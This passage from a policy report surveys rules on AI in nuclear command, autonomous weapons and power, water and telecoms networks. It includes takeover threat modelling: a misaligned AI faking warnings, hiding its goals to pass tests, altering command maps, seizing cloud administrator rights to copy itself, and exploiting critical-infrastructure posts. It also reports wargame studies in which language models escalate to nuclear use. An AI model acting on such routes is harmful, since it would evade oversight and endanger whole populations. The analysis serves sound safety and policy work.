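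There is less public information about the later steps. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues in areas including protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expresses more concern in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), citing AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, much of it already in use in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Both accounts can be true. A president in a crisis would rely on ordinary intelligence as well as missile warnings, so AI could influence a nuclear decision even without being installed in a nuclear system.

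### What states have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in a 2022 joint working paper on reducing nuclear risk. They committed to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2025). The United States made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review (SIPRI, 2026). Both are declarations of policy, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them.

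Taken literally, "informing" covers warning and advice as well as the launch. But SIPRI (2025) points out that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. For example, software that discards false tracks determines which tracks an officer sees. A government could call that step critical and have a person check the discarded tracks, or call it routine and leave it to the software.

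In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people must control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their joint statement is not a treaty, and it is narrower than the 2022 wording because it does not cover the information behind the decision. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, welcomed it as a precedent but noted that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice.

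Sources disagree about Russia. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts it among the states that have affirmed human control, along with India and Pakistan. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia has made no pledge of the kind made by the United States, China, Britain and France. The sources seem to differ on how explicit a statement must be to count. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

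In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the subject by 118 votes to nine. Resolutions of this kind don't bind states. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The three governments that made the 2022 promise all voted against the resolution. The foundation sees a divide between nuclear-armed and other states over the role of nuclear weapons. That fits most of the opponents, but three of the nine have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

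### What American law says

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, is law but does not ban AI from nuclear systems. Its first half gives Congress's opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks if the armed forces take care. Its second half declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The section sets no penalty and requires no report to Congress, so it leaves the executive to judge whether a particular use of AI complies.

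Congress was considering a stronger rule in 2026. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would bar the use of autonomy and AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If this wording became law, a president could not withdraw it by changing a policy document. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described passage of the Senate's wider rules on military AI as uncertain. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

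Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further in two ways. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, a ban the committee did not adopt. It would also bar AI from "the execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. The second provision matters because a machine that carries out a president's order has arguably not decided anything, so a ban only on AI decisions might allow the armed forces to replace launch crews with AI. That would remove the last people who could refuse an unlawful order.

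The Gillibrand bill lets the defence secretary ask Congress to approve particular autonomous weapons, but not exceptions to the nuclear ban, so the ban is categorical on paper. However, another part of the bill lists AI for nuclear targeting and launch among the uses that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. The ban would presumably prevail, but a final law should remove the contradiction.

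### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a report could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation.

A ban on AI launch decisions would have made no difference that night, because no machine had the authority to launch. People would have decided whether to launch based on a false warning. A misaligned AI system in the warning network could exploit the same weakness by reporting an attack that was not happening, and it would not need access to any weapons.

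Agahi argues that AI could also make false alarms rarer. Software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. But a warning system has to be extraordinarily accurate before an alarm is more likely to be real than false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system always detects an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about 9% would be real.

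Petrov was right to doubt an alarm that was probably false. People tend to trust automation more when it is reliable, so officers may find alarms harder to doubt as the warning system improves.

### Perimeter and the limits of "human control"

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If not, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz say Perimeter may still be active in some form.

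A person therefore made the last decision, and Perimeter might satisfy a rule that requires only that. But the machine determined when the leadership had lost its authority and who received it. The officer in the bunker would have had little way to check whether the leaders were dead or only out of contact. A rule that protects human control would have to cover the transfer of authority as well as the launch.

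Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so a ban that covered only machine learning would miss it. The Senate committee's wording is safer because it covers autonomy as well as AI. Some American writers have called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to respond.

### What fail-safe reviews would add

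A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. It argues that advanced AI casts doubt on three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can establish whether they work, and that human judgement remains central.

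The first benefit would be a list of where AI is in use, which no launch ban requires. Without one, nobody can tell whether two supposedly separate warnings depend on the same software. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, a single fault could produce both alarms, perhaps as often as once in 10,000 days, and officers would take the agreement as confirmation.

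The European Leadership Network says leaders should, at a minimum, know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Reviewers could also test these conditions by planting errors in exercises, as they could for officers who review targets.

In February the European Leadership Network (2026) urged the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures. Fail-safe reviews are easier to accept than a treaty because a state can examine its own systems without showing them to a rival, but for the same reason they offer little reassurance to anyone else. They also restrict nothing by themselves, because a government could read the findings and leave the software in place.

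### Why a state might want an automated threat

The promises assume that states don't want to hand launch decisions to machines. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) argues that some may be tempted to. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A computer doesn't fear destruction, so a leader who had handed it the decision could make a more believable threat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

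A test of the idea in Britain used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and Western intelligence confirms that Russia has switched it on.

In a survey of 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. Faced with that threat, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

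The third survey, of 117 members of Parliament, gave nearly the reverse result. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

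The evidence suggests that states might be tempted to automate nuclear threats, but it does not prove that doing so would give them an advantage. Respondents faced no real danger, and the scenario left no doubt that the system was on, whereas NATO might suspect a bluff in a real crisis. Many respondents also supported defying the threat in either version (42–47% in the first survey). Still, the argument identifies a weakness in voluntary promises, because the same loss of control that makes automation dangerous would make the threat believable. A state that wanted to frighten its opponents would have a reason to break its promise publicly.

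### Crises played by language models

Nobody has published a record of AI advising a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models into simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, had five models each play all eight nations in a 14-turn game, with three scenarios run ten times per model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%.

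*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more intense contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models fired tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a random accident built into the game raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

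The framing of the crisis had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story, because they came with particular scenarios. Even so, a model that seemed restrained in one set of tests was much less restrained in another.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8–22%. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

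Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure is per game and the second is per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would require a rate of about 9% per decision. So Payne's models were more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but by less than the two figures suggest. A low rate per answer is also less reassuring in a long crisis, when an adviser answers many questions.

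The language of the prompt can change the results as much as a deadline can. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%. Most of the other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The prompt also told the models that their leaders expected to win.

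These studies can show that a model's advice depends on details that shouldn't decide a nuclear crisis, such as the language it reasons in, but not how often an AI adviser would recommend a strike in a real crisis. The games used invented states and artificial rewards, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. None of the three 2026 studies gave human players the same test, so they don't show whether people would have been more restrained. The studies also leave out the officials who would receive the advice and might reject it.

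The models Payne tested never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, so AI advisers might also neglect concessions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out creative solutions. In 1962, President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis with a concession, secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A launch ban would leave a president free to reject every option an AI offered, but it would not ensure that those options included a concession.

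## What limits apply to AI in conventional weapons and command?

Most nuclear-armed states say that a person must decide on a nuclear launch, but they have made no comparable promise about other weapons. Many governments accept some autonomy in missiles, drones and air defences, and their rules mainly concern how a commander keeps control of it. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

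### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A gun battery that waits for an officer's approval before firing is one example. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it, as with a gun battery that fires unless an officer intervenes.

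The boundary is less clear for groups of targets. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected each target.

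Weapons of both types must let commanders and operators exercise what the directive calls "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define that phrase, and American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. A ship's gun may have seconds to hit an incoming missile, whereas a drone may spend hours searching for a target. But without a definition, it is hard to show that a given level of judgment is too low.

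Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require this, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can work without an operator after activation. Just Security nevertheless found no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out.

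Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the head of research the first time and the head of acquisition the second. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or seeks an operator's input if it can't. They also check that it works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires new reviews.

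Several kinds of weapon skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones, provided they target equipment and not people;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely in a war, when an untested weapon could do the most harm.

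### Accidents, unlawful killing and takeover

The directive is mainly a safeguard against accidents and unlawful killing. Its examples of failure include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", but the reviews don't address a system that behaves well in order to pass them. Reviewers are expected to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, not to eliminate the risk.

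Some of the directive's requirements would still hinder a takeover. A drone that can attack only within ten kilometres and for one hour is of little use for seizing power, whatever its goals are. An operator's ability to switch it off also helps. These limits work only if the AI cannot change them. The directive requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, but it doesn't expressly require a separate mechanism to enforce the limits on time and area.

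Sometimes only procedure keeps a weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. Under the directive, letting the drones attack without that approval would normally require a senior review, but an intruder who controlled their software could skip it.

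### Software that is not a weapon

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's networks therefore does not need review under the directive, although other military rules may apply. This is a serious gap in preventing AI takeover, because such an agent would already have hacking tools, internet access and permission to attack computers.

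The exclusion may also cover software that plans operations, ranks targets and directs weapons to their destinations. Just Security says it is unclear how the directive would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multistep operations.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that such software can itself be a weapon. The directive's definition depends on what a system does, so software can meet it without being a physical device. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike will soon be able to select and attack targets without an operator, and would then meet the definition as fully as a drone does. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to apply the directive to any agent with this ability, whether it runs inside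 a munition or commands one.

CSIS devotes most of its analysis to urging the United States to build such software faster, and it warns that Russia is learning from every battle while Washington deliberates. Its proposal matters for preventing AI takeover because it would extend the reviews, the limits on time and area, and the off switch to the software that directs the force.

The proposed definition would still leave out software that only makes recommendations. For example, it wouldn't cover Maven's target suggestions in the Iran war if people approved each strike. A rule meant to prevent AI takeover would also have to account for how much commanders rely on such advice.

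### Why command software gives more leverage than a drone

An attack drone usually strikes once, but software that coordinates drones can direct thousands of strikes. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its battlefield software, Delta, links them, but mainly shares information and helps to coordinate people. An AI system with full authority over a network of that size would control most of an army's firepower.

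The software also reduces the number of people who could refuse. CSIS says that hitting a target with one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Launching 1,000 such attacks at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, any of whom might object to an unlawful order or notice something odd. If software let one operator oversee 50 drones, 20 people would be enough. CSIS presents smaller crews as a benefit because they put fewer soldiers in danger, but they would also make it easier for a misaligned AI system or a general plotting a coup to use the drones.

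Unlike a drone, command software can also direct people. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians into a shared map. A system that altered such a map could make one unit withdraw and another fire on its own side, while every soldier believed the orders were genuine. Commanders who became suspicious might have no other picture of the battle to compare it with. They might also hesitate to switch the software off in the middle of a war, because their units would then lose track of one another.

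This leverage is limited because people still load, launch and repair the drones, and most drones fail if jamming cuts their radio link. CSIS says nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, although it also describes Russia as fielding "fully autonomous systems". Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without an operator. As such drones improve, jamming will become a weaker safeguard against the people or AI systems that send them.

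Keeping command systems separate also limits what any one of them can do. CSIS objects that the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building or buying their own, and wants a single layer that can integrate any approved drone from any service. An Army scout drone could then direct a Navy munition that happened to be closer to the target. This is a real military advantage, but a fault or a hostile AI in that layer could affect every service at once. Separate systems reduce that risk, though imperfectly, since more than one service has a contract for Maven. CSIS also wants the government to own the layer, which would keep it out of a company's control but would not stop a president or general from using it in a coup.

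In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and improve drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon also requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225 million the group started with in late 2025.

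### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon may have approved a revision without announcing it, though it published the 2023 version.

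The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version of the directive might contain. According to CSIS, it treats AI as several layers of technology and requires "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's results and correct them. This requirement applies to AI systems as well as the munitions they direct, which would support extending the directive to command software. The memorandum also aims to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare, according to Just Security. A new version could therefore cover more systems but make approval easier.

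Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months, which is a good reason to review it often. But each annual review also gives officials a chance to remove a safeguard that has become inconvenient. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a reasonable expectation about accidents, which harm the army that causes them, but it is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI system that hides its goals may look reliable.

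### What Congress may put into law

A directive can change without a vote, and several senators proposed firmer rules in 2026. The *AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page summary of Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill from her office, lists three prohibited uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. Her office argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI, but it explains the third ban as ensuring that people set the bounds within which AI uses lethal force. A commander who fixed an area and a time and then let the weapon choose its targets might comply with that ban.

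The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is more favorable to the technology. It would set a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under continuous human oversight. Its reviews would cover AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, which seems to address CSIS's complaint. But it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could include planning software.

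The bill also claims to settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It creates level 1 for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and level 2 for weapons that pose more. These levels rate the danger of the weapon but do not specify whether a commander has to approve each shot, supervise or set limits in advance.

An exception in the bill would allow weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The defence secretary would have to find, after a review, that such a weapon was safer and more reliable for the job than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. That veto is a check on the executive, but the finding would rest on test results, which are weak evidence about a system that recognises tests. An exempt weapon would also escape the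 bill's requirement that operators keep a way to deactivate it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act, which contains the ban on AI nuclear launch decisions, largely follows Coons and Reed on conventional weapons too. Liang lists what it would demand of autonomous systems:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or stop the system;
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
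- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The stop control and the manual fallback do most to limit a takeover, provided they work even when the system resists. The records could help investigators distinguish a wrong database entry from a wrong decision by the software. The draft would also set up a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Minor incidents may be the only warning of a misaligned system, and units would otherwise have little reason to report them to each other.

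Other parts of the draft could affect whether these safeguards would work. It would have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' skills, since manual control is useful only if soldiers can still do the job. Much of the testing would go to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. And like the directive, the draft does not define human judgment, as NOTUS points out.

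The House committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let the department largely write its own limits. The full House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

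The final act was not yet public on 4 December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach limits on chip exports to China, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days. Until it does, nobody outside the negotiations can know whether it keeps the Senate's requirements, the House's instruction to the Pentagon, or neither.

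### Rules beyond the United States

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025, and Just Security reported in mid-2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree on what an autonomous weapon is. A treaty would be harder for one government to drop than a policy document. But a ban on weapons that choose their own targets might not cover software that plans a campaign and leaves the final approval to an officer.

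In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal weapons that act without human control throughout their operation, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. The inability to be stopped and the unexpected learning resemble a loss of control more closely than anything in the American directive. But if a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, the ban would cover little, because a working off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon.

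Britain and NATO rely on principles. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either live supervision or limits set in advance can satisfy this requirement. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles, including the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Both policies cover military AI more broadly than the American directive, so they can apply to planning software. But both let armed forces decide how much control is enough, and neither limits how many weapons one system may command.

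The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption ends if someone puts the same system to civilian use. An AI system that helps to run a city's electricity supply can therefore face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, while one used only to choose artillery targets is exempt.

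## What limits apply to AI in power, water and communications networks?

Utilities use the term *operational technology* for computers that run physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. A fault in these computers can do more harm than one in billing software, because it can cut off a city's electricity. The limits on AI in these computers come from binding law, official advice and older safety rules written without AI in mind. None of them bans AI from running a power grid, a waterworks or a telephone network.

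### How computers run physical equipment

Most operational technology works as a loop. At a water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water, a small industrial computer (a programmable logic controller) compares the reading with a target, and a pump adjusts the dose. Staff monitor the process and change the targets through a supervisory system, which gathers readings from many controllers.

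Office computer systems leave more room for error than a waterworks does. A company can restart a mail server at night, patch it every month and restore lost files from a backup. A waterworks can't stop the supply for an update, its controllers may be decades old, and a backup can't repair a burned-out pump. Many older controllers also execute any command they receive, because their designers assumed that only staff could send one.

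CISA's December 2025 guidance sorts this equipment into layers using the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks. The last column below adds what a faulty or hostile AI system would gain in each layer.

| Layer | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists | What control would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, breakers | Source of data for training models | False readings, direct physical action |
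| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads | Power to push one machine past its limits |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults | A whole process, and what staff see of it |
| 3 | Site-wide monitoring | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | Influence over staff decisions |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work | Passwords, plans and a possible way in |

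AI in the lower layers of a plant's network typically consists of simple predictive models, while language models usually work in the business network on data exported from the plant. This separates language models, the kind of AI in most takeover scenarios, from the controls for physical equipment such as valves, though they are moving closer to those controls.

### Which posts give real leverage

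Grid dispatch has the widest effect within the power system, because one control room sets the output of the large plants in a whole region. Protection settings are less visible but can do more lasting damage. They set how much current or voltage a relay tolerates before it disconnects a line. Settings that are too strict switch off healthy lines, while loose ones can let a fault destroy a transformer that takes years to replace.

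An AI system that controlled a waterworks could poison or cut off the water supply, but usually for only one town. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so it would need to control a great many of them to threaten the country. That protection disappears if thousands of them run the same vendor's software.

Telecoms routing matters because people need communications to organise a response. Routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and a network that stops announcing its addresses can't be reached from the rest of the internet. In October 2021 a mistaken maintenance command cut Facebook off in this way for about six hours, and its engineers lost the remote tools they would normally have used to fix the problem.

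Cloud administrator may be the most useful role for a misaligned AI system. Administrator rights can cover customers in every sector, including utilities that run supervisory software in the cloud, and they give the system somewhere to run copies of itself.

### What AI does in control rooms now

Most documented uses of AI in these networks help operators make decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes models that give operators real-time recommendations. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a tool from a US national laboratory that helps operators make sense of alarms. The tool runs on a model inside the building, so it needs no link to an outside company. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a talk from the same laboratory, says such tools are appealing because even ordinary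 weather can set off large numbers of alarms. But software that sorts alarms also influences which ones people notice, as missile-warning software does when it discards false tracks.

Utility Dive reports that utilities also use deep learning for weather and load forecasts, tree-trimming plans, demand response and the coordination of small power sources. The last two deserve the closest attention because the software's output may go straight to thousands of customers' batteries and thermostats.

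AI tools are also increasingly embedded in the networks that US grid rules protect. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, reported this in October 2026 after a year of cybersecurity audits, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways. No public account yet describes an AI system in a control room causing a blackout or contaminating a water supply.

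### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is the most direct law on the subject. Its list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop or sell them) must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document the design, log events automatically and protect the system against attack. They must also make it possible for people to overrule or stop the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

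These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The stated reason is delays to the technical standards and national bodies that companies need to comply.

The Act will cover a system already in service on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A private grid company that installs AI in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged would never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider may also dispute whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, although a new model could alter the system's behaviour more than any other update.

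The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance, with no bearing on safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A company selling dispatch software might call it a performance tool and argue that relays and human dispatchers would contain any mistake. A regulator could reply that blackouts kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

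The 2024 Act's preamble gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. An AI system that administers customers' servers in such a centre could do far more to aid a takeover, yet it fits the definition less clearly. The preamble also excludes components meant only for cybersecurity, which would include the security software that locks out administrators in RAND's scenario. The Act aims to prevent accidents that hurt people, so it covers systems an AI could use to take over only where they also pose that risk.

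Operators are still bound by the cybersecurity directive NIS2, the directive on the resilience of critical entities, and energy law, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The Maritime Executive's *EU Implements New Critical Infrastructure Risk System* explains that the resilience directive gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify critical operators, which must then assess their vulnerabilities. An operator could include its AI systems in that assessment well before December 2027.

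### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain is more detailed than the Act but not binding. Its firmest statement, which is close to a prohibition, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible falsehoods.

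Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job without AI. If they choose AI, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no persistent connection back into it. They urge particular caution with AI that rewrites control logic, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Such systems should require a person to intervene at certain points, for instance when a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading.

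The guidance also covers AI that operators did not choose but that vendors now build into industrial devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to write contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI, let the operator switch it off, and state whether the device can run without the vendor's cloud. A small water utility may have little power to demand these terms, which is one reason to put them into law.

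### American rules for electricity and nuclear plants

The main cybersecurity rules for the US grid are binding. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write reliability standards for the bulk power system, and companies that break the standards face fines. NERC describes the bulk power system as the facilities and control systems needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, and the generation that supports it. The cybersecurity standards, known as CIP (critical infrastructure protection), don't ban AI but restrict it mainly through general rules on access to systems and changes to them.

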